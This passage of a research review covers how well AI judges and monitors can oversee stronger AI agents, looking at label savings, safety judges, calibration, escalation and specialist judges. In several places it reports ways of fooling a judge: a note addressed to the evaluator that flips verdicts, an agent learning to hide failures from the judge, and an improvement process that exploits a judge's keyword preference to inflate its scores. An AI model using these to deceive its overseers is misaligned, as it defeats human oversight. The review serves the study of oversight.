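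If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, experts who check 1,000 random answers will find about 100 mistakes and can estimate the model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. A judge whose verdicts are also 90% correct could flag all 100 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, but also flag 100 good answers, and so estimate the model's accuracy at 80%.

To correct this figure, experts have to find out how often the judge is wrong. But the judge is wrong as often as the model is, so counting its mistakes takes as many labels as counting the model's mistakes would have. Correcting the judge's figure in full therefore saves nothing. Statisticians can do better by giving the judge's verdicts only part of the weight, in this case half. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and the judge can check as many answers as they like, the number of labels they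 need is

$$1{,}000 \times (1-\rho^2)$$

Here $\rho^2$ is 4/9, so 556 labels are enough instead of 1,000. The theorem shows that $\rho^2$ can never exceed 1/2 under its assumptions, so a judge can save at most 500 of the 1,000 labels. Many judges save far fewer. A judge that approves everything saves none, even though it also agrees with the truth 90% of the time in this example.

Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were often well below half. On a large set of exam questions, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below half when the model being judged was better than its judge.

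The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at the task. The limit may therefore not apply to a judge that is very bad at the task if judging is easier, as it is for a proof checker. It might also not apply to a judge trained for one kind of verdict. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises to a factor of eight, so 125 labels could replace 1,000.

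The theorem is also about averages. An overseer whose verdicts are useless for estimating an agent's accuracy might still stop it from deleting a database, a possibility Dorner and colleagues did not set out to test.

### Safety judges and general benchmarks

Capability seems to matter less when the judge has to apply somebody's rules. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models judged whether requests to an AI system, or its replies, were unsafe. Ten were general models, from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2, and three had extra training as safety judges.

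The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on three sets of cases. The first has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. The second has 194 English prompts that use slang or refer to events after July 2024, a date chosen because the training data for many of the models ends around then. The third is a sample of 1,000 unsafe requests with replies, and the judge decides whether each reply complies. The researchers also compared the ten general models' judging scores with their results on standard tests of knowledge and of following instructions.

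No test consistently predicted which models would judge well. Knowledge tests came closest, with average correlations of 0.62 on the multilingual prompts and 0.68 on the recent English ones. Skill at following instructions had no significant correlation with judging on any of the three sets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the worst judges of the multilingual prompts and the best judge of the recent English ones. The smallest model had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst safety judge in Korean.

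The study covers only ten models, so it is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.91. The study does show that it is risky to pick a safety judge by its general test scores, or to assume that a good judge of one set of cases will be good at another.

Part of the explanation is that the judges weren't really applying the policy they received. They did as well without a written policy as with one, presumably because the policy resembled what they had learned in training. When the researchers changed the policy, for example by making all mentions of self-harm acceptable and all sexual content unsafe, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, when they should have changed more than 15%. Renaming "safe" and "unsafe" as categories 1 and 2 more than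 doubled the number of changes, although it didn't always make the verdicts more accurate. So the judges could often follow the new rules, but their training about safety interfered.

Information could also make up for some lack of capability. When the researchers explained the new slang and events, the judges' average score on those prompts rose by about a tenth. Llama 70B and Command A, two of the less capable models, became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A less capable overseer can therefore judge better than a more capable one if only the less capable one knows what a word means.

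The judges in this study assessed only requests and replies that people or models had already written. No agent was adapting its behaviour to get past them, so the study can't show whether general capability would matter more against an agent that was.

### Correct answers, preferences and rules

These results differ largely because they involve different kinds of verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language models as judges, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 when the judges had to identify the objectively correct answer, but only from 0.38 to 0.51 when they had to predict which answer people would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the far smaller Qwen 3 8B by 0.88 to 0.29 on correctness but only by 0.49 to 0.41 on preferences. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on preferences but twentieth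 on correctness.

General ability therefore helps most when a judge has to work out the right answer. It helps less when people's tastes set the standard. A judge applying a written policy can also understand the policy and still apply a different one. The oversight games mostly reward working out the right answer, so it makes sense that more capable overseers usually did better in them. The factor-of-two limit applies in all these cases because it depends on how accurate a judge is, not on where the accuracy comes from.

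Subramanian (2026), *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gives stronger evidence that general capability predicts good judging. It tests 14 decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Two public rankings that contain no judging tasks predicted the models' accuracy as judges of correctness and preference, with correlations of 0.96 across 12 models and 0.95 across nine. The correlations fall to 0.89 and 0.78 without one family of small models. However, the rankings test the same sort of quick decision that the judges had to make, so they should predict judging better than a knowledge exam would.

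But they predicted only accuracy. Subramanian also took wrong answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator, to see whether it would change the verdict. The note reversed 49% of the correct verdicts from Mercury-Decide, one of the five most accurate decision models, but none of those from DReX-Max, which was about as accurate. An agent trying to pass inspection can write such a note, so this difference could matter more than several points of accuracy.

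Alloula and colleagues advise testing each judge on the cases it will actually face. That requires true labels, which are hard to get for an agent that is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies here, so AI judges no more accurate than the agent can at most halve the number of labels needed to measure its performance.

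## Can a weak judge become reliable by knowing when it may be wrong?

A judge that gets a quarter of its cases wrong could still be reliable if it declined to rule on that quarter. It would need a way to tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong before anyone checks them. Language models can state how confident they are, and they assign a probability to each verdict as they write it, but either signal can be misleading. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' confidence greatly overstates how often they are right.

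### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a judge's verdicts into groups by confidence. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

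Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. An imaginary judge with 100 verdicts might look like this:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to a calibration error of 0.115. The judge is right 72% of the time, but its average confidence is 83.5%.

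Accuracy doesn't determine calibration error. If the judge gave the same verdicts but claimed certainty every time, it would still be right 72% of the time and its calibration error would be 0.28. If it claimed 72% confidence every time, the error would be zero. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which cases to pass on, because right and wrong verdicts would get the same score, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

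A judge's confidence therefore also has to tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 if every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 if confidence is no guide, and 0.62 for the judge in the table.

A model can be badly overconfident and still rank problems usefully by how likely it is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average answer was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Answering 50% every time would have given a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Yet the model's AUROC, the chance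 that it gave a randomly chosen problem it settled a higher probability than one it didn't, was 0.71. It settled three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89%, and only two of the 42 it rated below 60%.

Developers who have some labelled cases can correct a judge's inflated confidence scores, for example by reading every "95%" as 80%. This correction keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a judge that is most confident when it is wrong.

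### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge's confidence to determine when that judge may decide a case. Each judge compares two answers and predicts which one most people would prefer. The method is still in use, but the figures are mainly of historical interest because the judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, models from 2023 and 2024 that are now far behind current ones.

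A weak judge first needs a better measure of its own confidence. The researchers show the judge a few choices made by one human rater and ask it to predict that rater's next choice. They repeat this with examples from up to five raters and average the probabilities. If the simulated raters disagree, confidence is low. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this cut Mistral-7B's calibration error from 0.374 to 0.075. That made it better calibrated than the stronger GPT-4-turbo, whose error was 0.217 when the researchers used the probability of its verdict as its confidence.

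Much of that advantage came from how confidence was measured. With simulated raters, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error fell to 0.095 on the same test, and on a set of summaries it was well below Mistral's, at 0.039 against 0.103. GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also better at separating its correct AlpacaEval verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 against Mistral's 0.63. Mistral's confidence had become a good guide to how often it was wrong, but it was much less useful for identifying which verdicts were wrong.

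The next step is to choose a threshold. The judge rules only if its confidence reaches the threshold, and the aim is to guarantee that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge rules}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of wrong verdicts that the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance of setting the threshold too low because of an unlucky sample.

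The researchers find the threshold using 400 to 500 cases that people have already labelled. They start with a threshold so high that the judge rules only when it is almost certain, then lower it step by step, which lets the judge rule on more cases but usually raises its error rate. At each step they calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the sample, and they stop before that rate exceeds $\alpha$.

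Suppose that at one threshold the judge rules on 200 cases and gets 20 wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but a judge with a true error rate of 13% would get 20 or fewer wrong about one time in ten. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the threshold is therefore strict enough for an $\alpha$ of 0.15 but not for 0.10. When the researchers used GPT-4-turbo alone and relied on the observed rate without allowing for luck, they met a target of 85% agreement in only 54% of 1,000 trials, compared with 91% for the full method.

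Cases that the first judge declines go to a stronger judge. The researchers set that judge's threshold using only the labelled cases that the first judge declined. A third judge gets the cases that the second declines, and any that it also declines get no ruling. Each judge gets a third of $\delta$. The chain's error rate is an average of the three judges' error rates, so it stays below $\alpha$ if all three do.

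On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. The chain of two weaker models and GPT-4-turbo agreed with people more than 80% of the time on the 79.1% of cases it judged, and the weaker models decided 88.1% of the cases judged. A chain without GPT-4-turbo also reached 80% agreement, at about an eighth of the cost, but judged only 68% of cases.

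Weak judges agreed with people more often than a strong one did, partly because they could skip the hard cases. People found those cases hard too. On average, 82% of human raters sided with the majority on cases the chain skipped, compared with 90% on cases it decided.

### The price of a weak judge

A fairer comparison lets both judges skip cases and holds them to the same error rate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did this in *SCOPE* with four judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each judge the two answers in both orders and averaged the results, so that a judge that favours the first answer counts as unsure. They proved that their guarantee on the error rate holds however weak the judge is, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones. With the limit set at 10%, all four judges had error rates just below it.

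A weak judge can be as reliable as a strong one on the cases it decides, but it leaves many more for someone else to decide. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the smallest judge ruled on 25% of cases and the largest on 54%. With errors limited to 5%, these shares fell to 2% and 7%.

These methods limit the overall share of wrong verdicts, and where only 1% of actions are bad, a judge can meet a 5% limit by approving everything. A useful limit for approvals would have to be far below the base rate of bad actions, and a few hundred labels can't show that a judge meets it. A judge that makes no errors on 500 labelled cases could still have a true error rate of almost 0.5%, at 90% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,300 labelled cases with no errors.

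In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) set separate error limits for approvals and rejections. Their judges read records of AI agents at work and decide whether each agent completed its task. The best judge for one set of web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, could reject 70% of the records automatically with at most 10% of those rejections wrong. On another set, in which agents used software tools, the same model could not meet the limit at all. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of judging could reject 59% of the first set and 30% of the second.

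Those figures are only for rejections. The researchers could rarely guarantee approvals at a practical error rate, so people still had to check almost everything that might pass. In this report's terms, the guarantee limits the share of alarms that are false but doesn't limit misses. No judge could meet the limit on one set of programming tasks, where hidden tests decided whether the code worked and the record didn't show the test results.

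Gan and colleagues also found that the usual calculation wrongly treats every labelled case as independent. Several attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 40 attempts may contain little more information than two independent ones. On another set of web tasks, the usual method let a judge decide 98% of cases, with what was supposed to be a 5% chance of exceeding the error limit. When the researchers redrew the sample of tasks, the judge exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time. They fixed this by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts when setting the threshold.

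### Better measures of confidence

Simulated raters have not worked well in every test. Badshah and colleagues retested them with two newer judges, and averaging over both orders gave a higher AUROC than simulated raters in every comparison. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that with Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, verdicts with higher confidence from simulated raters did not reliably agree more with people. This can ruin the search for a threshold, because the search starts with the most confident verdicts and stops as soon as too many are wrong.

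Another approach estimates confidence from the judge's internal activity, recorded after the judge has put its doubts into words. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers from inside the model to estimate the chance that its verdict is right. On questions with correct answers, the probe cut the calibration error of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge from 0.131 to 0.025 and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 0.174 to 0.075. As with Mistral and GPT-4-turbo, the small judge did better than the large one when it had the better measure of confidence, but when both Llama judges had a probe, the large one was better calibrated.

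The probes' confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench, an easier test. The small judge's calibration error there was 0.145 with the probe and 0.038 with its own stated confidence. A judge that always states near-certainty looks well calibrated when nearly all its verdicts are right, so good calibration on easy cases is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

More capable models also tend to be better at stating their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model had the better Brier score. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 83% correctly and tied for the best Brier score among the models, 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and a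 minute per question answered 71% correctly but scored 0.105. This was a single volunteer, and the test measured answering rather than judging, but the result shows that well-founded doubt can make up for considerably lower accuracy.

An overseer can also be better calibrated about an agent's work than the agent is. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own chemistry claims with the share of those claims that passed an external check. The check had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' own confidence.

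### When the agent changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases are like the labelled ones, so that shuffling the two together would make no difference. Jung and colleagues tested this by using answers from some models to set thresholds, then judging answers from others. The guarantee still held in over 90% of trials, though the judges ruled on fewer cases. But the researchers had divided the models at random, so the new ones were no stronger on average.

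A judge that used to work can become unreliable when agents get stronger. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a November 2026 study of fiction, used an AI judge that had agreed well with people in its original setting. The judge compared newer stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it only 55% of the time. The judge seems to have been responding partly to surface style.

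A judge can't detect this kind of change from its own scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple case in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Two batches of answers look the same to the judge, so it gives them all the same score, but a quarter of the answers are correct in the first batch and three quarters in the second. Any probability the judge reports will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of the batches, and only labels can show which.

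Their experiments suggest that a few labels from the new task help, but not enough. They adjusted the confidence of mostly small judges using labels from one kind of task, then tested the judges on another. The simplest adjustment made the judges' probabilities worse in 13% of cases. Using 16 labels from the new task instead reduced that to 9%, but the average calibration error was still 0.25. Some changes of setting do less damage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average error of only 0.08 when its method moved between languages, even though the formal guarantee no longer applied.

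Training an agent against the judge is a harder case because it shifts the agent's answers toward whatever the judge rewards. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the meaning of a score can change even if users' requests stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic process for improving an agent raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting the judge's preference for certain keywords, without any real improvement.

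One possible repair is to give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the agent's new answers, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) does during training. This requires that such cases exist. When Afrin and Shihab reweighted between different kinds of task, it made almost no difference because the tasks had so little in common. If training leads an agent to a trick it never used before, there may be no similar labelled example to give more weight to.

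Escalation doesn't solve this problem either, since a judge escalates only the cases it is unsure about. An answer that fools the weak judge into being confident never reaches the strong one, and layered monitoring has the same gap. The human labels may also be wrong when the agent is more capable than the people judging it, unless research or debate helps those people. If the labels are wrong, a judge can meet its guarantee of agreement with people and still be wrong.

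### Estimating with a judge whose error rates are uncertain

Even a judge that is too unreliable to decide single cases can help to show how often an agent fails. Write $q$ for the share of answers that the judge flags. With $p$ for the share that are really bad, $m$ for the judge's miss rate and $f$ for its false alarm rate,

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's results for its error rates. If a judge flags 20% of answers, and it misses 20% of bad answers and flags 10% of good ones, then about 14% of the answers are bad. But developers rarely know these error rates exactly. If the judge misses between 15% and 25% of bad answers and flags between 8% and 12% of good ones, the share of bad answers could be anywhere from 11% to 18%.

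In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine such ranges with a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge verdicts. They first use the human labels to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. Then they find the values of $p$, $m$ and $f$ that best explain all the data while keeping $m$ and $f$ within their ranges. This prevents a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

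The gains are modest. The method reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group increased the reduction to about 30% when human labels were scarce. The main experiments provide little evidence about weak judges of strong agents, because the judge was much larger than the model it judged, for example a 70-billion-parameter Llama judging a 7-billion-parameter model.

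Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would help far more. In the example behind Dorner and colleagues' limit, the judge and model are both 90% accurate, and unlimited verdicts from the judge make 1,000 human labels worth 1,800. If developers already knew $m$ and $f$ exactly, 100,000 verdicts would make the same 1,000 labels worth about 45,000, by Shen and colleagues' formula. The limit doesn't apply here because the developers no longer have to learn the error rates from those labels.

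However, if the assumed error rates are wrong, collecting more verdicts from the judge will not correct the estimate. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. Suppose 1% of answers are bad and the judge has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Developers who believe the false alarm rate is 4% will estimate that 2.3% of answers are bad, more than twice the true figure. An error of one percentage point in the miss rate would hardly change the estimate.

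A large change in the miss rate can be more dangerous, because it can make an agent look safer. In the earlier example, 14% of answers were bad and the judge missed 20% of them. If the agent learns to hide its failures so well that the judge misses 60%, the judge will flag fewer answers. Developers who still use the old miss rate will estimate that only 6% of answers are bad, although 14% still are.

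## When does a narrow specialist judge better than a stronger generalist?

Training a weak judge on one narrow kind of case can make it better at telling good work from bad, sometimes enough for a small model to outperform a much larger one. Thresholds and better measures of confidence only help people decide when to rely on the judge.

In *JudgeLM*, an early attempt to train specialist judges, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers to 105,000 tasks from 11 language models and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and explain the scores. They then fine-tuned small models (trained existing models further) to produce the same scores and explanations. These judges agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. But a judge that copies GPT-4 perfectly also copies its mistakes, so a specialist needs verdicts from a better source to judge better than the best generalist.

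In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human verdicts to train Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters. Scout reads runs, the step-by-step records of an agent's work on a task. Human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. Gemini 3 Flash was given those marks and wrote an explanation for each run, and the researchers kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the marks. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs, then had it judge the same runs and rewarded correct verdicts.

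The reward had to discourage Scout from simply approving everything, since most steps in a run are correct. For a failed run, 70% of the reward depended on

$$(1-m)(1-f)$$

where $m$ and $f$ are Scout's miss rate and false alarm rate on single steps. A judge that approves every step has an $m$ of 1 and gets nothing. If the researchers had averaged the two factors instead of multiplying them, it would have got half marks. The other 30% depended on whether Scout correctly judged the run as a whole to have failed.

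### A small judge of long runs

Strong general models are bad at finding where a long run went wrong. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed runs in a computer terminal. Scout, a much smaller model, located first mistakes more accurately. The larger models also tended to err in one direction when judging whether a run had failed. On software, GPT-5.5 missed 18% of failed runs, but 39% of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of failed runs.

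Rahman and colleagues also let different judges choose which of several attempts at a task to submit. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |

The first test has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On the second test's 500 software tasks, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by three.

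A better procedure can also improve a generalist's judgement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a general model untrained for the job, but had it compare runs in pairs, score them on three criteria and repeat each evaluation eight times. This method solved about 78% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, about the same as Scout. Some of Scout's advantage may therefore come from how the researchers questioned the larger models, although a single pass by a 4-billion-parameter judge takes far less compute.

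Training matters most for small models when the work is judging whether an attempt succeeded. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that small general models can often solve terminal tasks but are much worse than a leading model at recognising which attempt succeeded. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), an untrained Qwen3 model approved nearly every failed coding run. After training, it caught 64% of failures.

Judging short answers is easier, so a specialist has less to add. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training, reached almost 90% agreement with the correct verdicts across eight tests.

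### The shelf life of a trained judge

Scout learned from the mistakes of particular agents, and the next generation may make different ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on weaker models' answers evaluate those of stronger models, mainly using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker models, released between June and October 2024, solved 17–26% of the problems. The stronger ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42–50%.

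The researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o judged each pair several times, explaining each verdict, and the researchers used the known answers to identify the right verdicts. They then fine-tuned three models to imitate the right verdicts, prefer them to wrong ones, or do both. In the test, each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer both times, so guessing would score about 25%.

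All nine combinations of model and method were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on stronger answers improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These are the results for judges that learned by both methods at once:

| Judge | Old training, weak answers | Old training, strong answers | New training, strong answers | No training, strong answers |
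|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 27.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 38.0% |

Outdated training explains only part of the drop. The untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points when the answers came from stronger models, and four of the nine trained judges lost less than their untrained versions. This fits the earlier finding that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence than the drop that training goes out of date, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same answers.

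An outdated specialist can still judge much better than a larger generalist. The Ministral judge with old training scored 53.3% on the strong answers, compared with 38.0% for an untrained model three times its size. But the study did not test any leading model as a judge, so it doesn't show how outdated a specialist can become before the best generalist judges better.

Giving an outdated judge a shorter course of training on stronger answers helped less than retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues tested this on three judges. The shorter course raised their scores on strong answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch raised them by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. Singh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, for two of the judges, the shorter course left little to gain from retraining from scratch, which is the opposite of what these raw scores indicate.

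Of the 18 judges, 17 did worse on problems absent from their training data, even though these problems came from the same collection and the same models answered them. The judge that was most accurate on familiar problems lost the most, 10.2 points. It may have partly remembered the solutions, which would help it judge new answers to familiar problems but would not help with new problems.

On a second set of questions, which relied more on knowledge in fields such as law and business, judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points when the answers came from stronger models. Retraining gained them 1.3 to 4.4 points. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore depends on the subject, and a rate measured in one field may not apply in another.

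### Where fresh verdicts come from

A specialist that oversees an improving agent needs regular retraining on the agent's latest work. Singh and colleagues could retrain theirs easily because they knew the answer to every problem. If nobody can tell whether a new agent's work is right, producing the training data requires the judgement the specialist was supposed to provide.

Even when people can judge the work, their verdicts may arrive late. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a translation judge that Google entered in a 2025 contest and had trained on human scores given between 2015 and 2023.

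Developers can get verdicts more cheaply by planting errors, since they know where they put them. But a judge may learn to recognise the planting instead of the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied runs of an agent playing a text game, with an error planted at one step of each run. By accident, the agent's written reasoning stopped after that step in almost every run, which could give the step away. Fine-tuned judges with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1.

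Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error. The accuracy of the smaller fine-tuned judges fell by 98 to 99 points and that of the larger ones by 31 to 36, while general models lost at most 9. The fine-tuned judges had been relying on where the reasoning stopped. An ordinary test on new runs could not reveal this, because those runs had the same flaw.

Scout is less exposed to this problem because the agents in its training data made their mistakes naturally. It also transferred to bioinformatics, a field absent from its training, where using it to choose among attempts at tasks raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. The gain is modest, but a judge that had learned only quirks of its training data would probably not have produced it.

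### Human specialists

People who know the field are another source of fresh verdicts. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 experts in European business, who wrote 413 questions about executive decisions based on cases from their own careers. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Grading six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours.

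An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models, solving 56.9% of the questions. Answers by experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 questions. This comparison favours the experts because they also wrote the questions and checklists, and rewrote each question until a small model met no more than 60% of its checklist. Still, these experts appear to be better at the task than the models they judged, so EuroExec does not test whether weak judges can oversee stronger agents.

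Arnal and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the experts' grading forms. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gaps between them. The experts' average quality scores ran from 3.04 to 4.14, and DeepSeek's from 2.72 to 4.54. DeepSeek therefore scored the weakest model below the pass mark of 3, while the experts scored it just above. An AI judge like this could help a company choose between models, but would be less reliable for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

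The AI judge agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. Ignoring ties, it put a pair of answers in the same order as an expert 74–76% of the time, while two experts agreed on the order roughly 67–72% of the time. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an effect of the AI judge's wider spread of scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because their measure depends on the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between scores. Perhaps each expert has particular tastes, while the AI judge follows the standards they share.

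The AI judge also had the experts' checklists, so it did not have to work out what a good answer should contain. A generalist with a specialist's checklist may need less expertise of its own. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), general models similarly judged translations using a detailed list of error types. They picked the better translation more often than seven of ten professional annotators did. Senior translators had set the standard for this comparison by revising those annotators' scores.

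EuroExec can't show whether the experts or the AI judge were right when they disagreed, because it used the experts' verdicts as the standard and did not follow up what happened when anyone acted on the advice.

### When narrow expertise lasts

Narrow expertise is most dependable when the task is stable and people know in advance how it can go wrong. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an AI judge with a program written to check specific office tasks. The program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the AI judge on 95. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the error is barely visible on screen, but a program that reads the cells detects it. But like FormalJudge's rules, the program checks only what its programmers thought to specify.

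Specialised judges often do badly when the standard changes. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that they adapted less well to custom criteria, such as harm to a brand, than general models of similar size. Training a model as a general-purpose judge doesn't reliably help. In *JudgePanel* (2026), even judge models with 70 billion parameters did not consistently beat ordinary models across four tests. But a compact judge ranked above much larger ones after extra training on the kind of case it would face.

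A specialist can also fall behind because generalists improve. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reports that all the top entries in a 2022 contest for translation judges were models fine-tuned on human verdicts. In the 2026 contest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, without such fine-tuning, scored 0.830 for agreement with people, while COMET22, a trained judge from 2022, scored 0.736. A simple formula that counts the letter sequences a translation shares with a human translation scored 0.746. A specialist trained on recent translations might have done better than COMET22.

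According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), developers had optimised some of the competing translation systems for the automatic judges that produced the ranking.

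## When is an independent judge worth more than a skilled one?

When developers build systems to please a particular judge, that judge's skill matters less. Even a judge that has no stake in the verdict and shares no blind spots with the agent can fail if the agent's account of events persuades it. An incorruptible judge therefore needs both independence and resistance to persuasion, neither of which requires it to be more capable than the agent.

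### No stake in the verdict

Some of the clearest evidence of how a stake in the outcome affects a judge's verdict comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India. The state requires many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollution from the chimneys and drains. The factories choose and pay their auditors, so a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, in which the factories no longer chose or paid some of the auditors.

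The auditors were qualified. Every four-person team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably took no readings. Under this system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of the reported readings were just below the limit. When engineers remeasured, they found 59% of readings above it.

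The experiment covered 473 factories. A randomly chosen half got a new system, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

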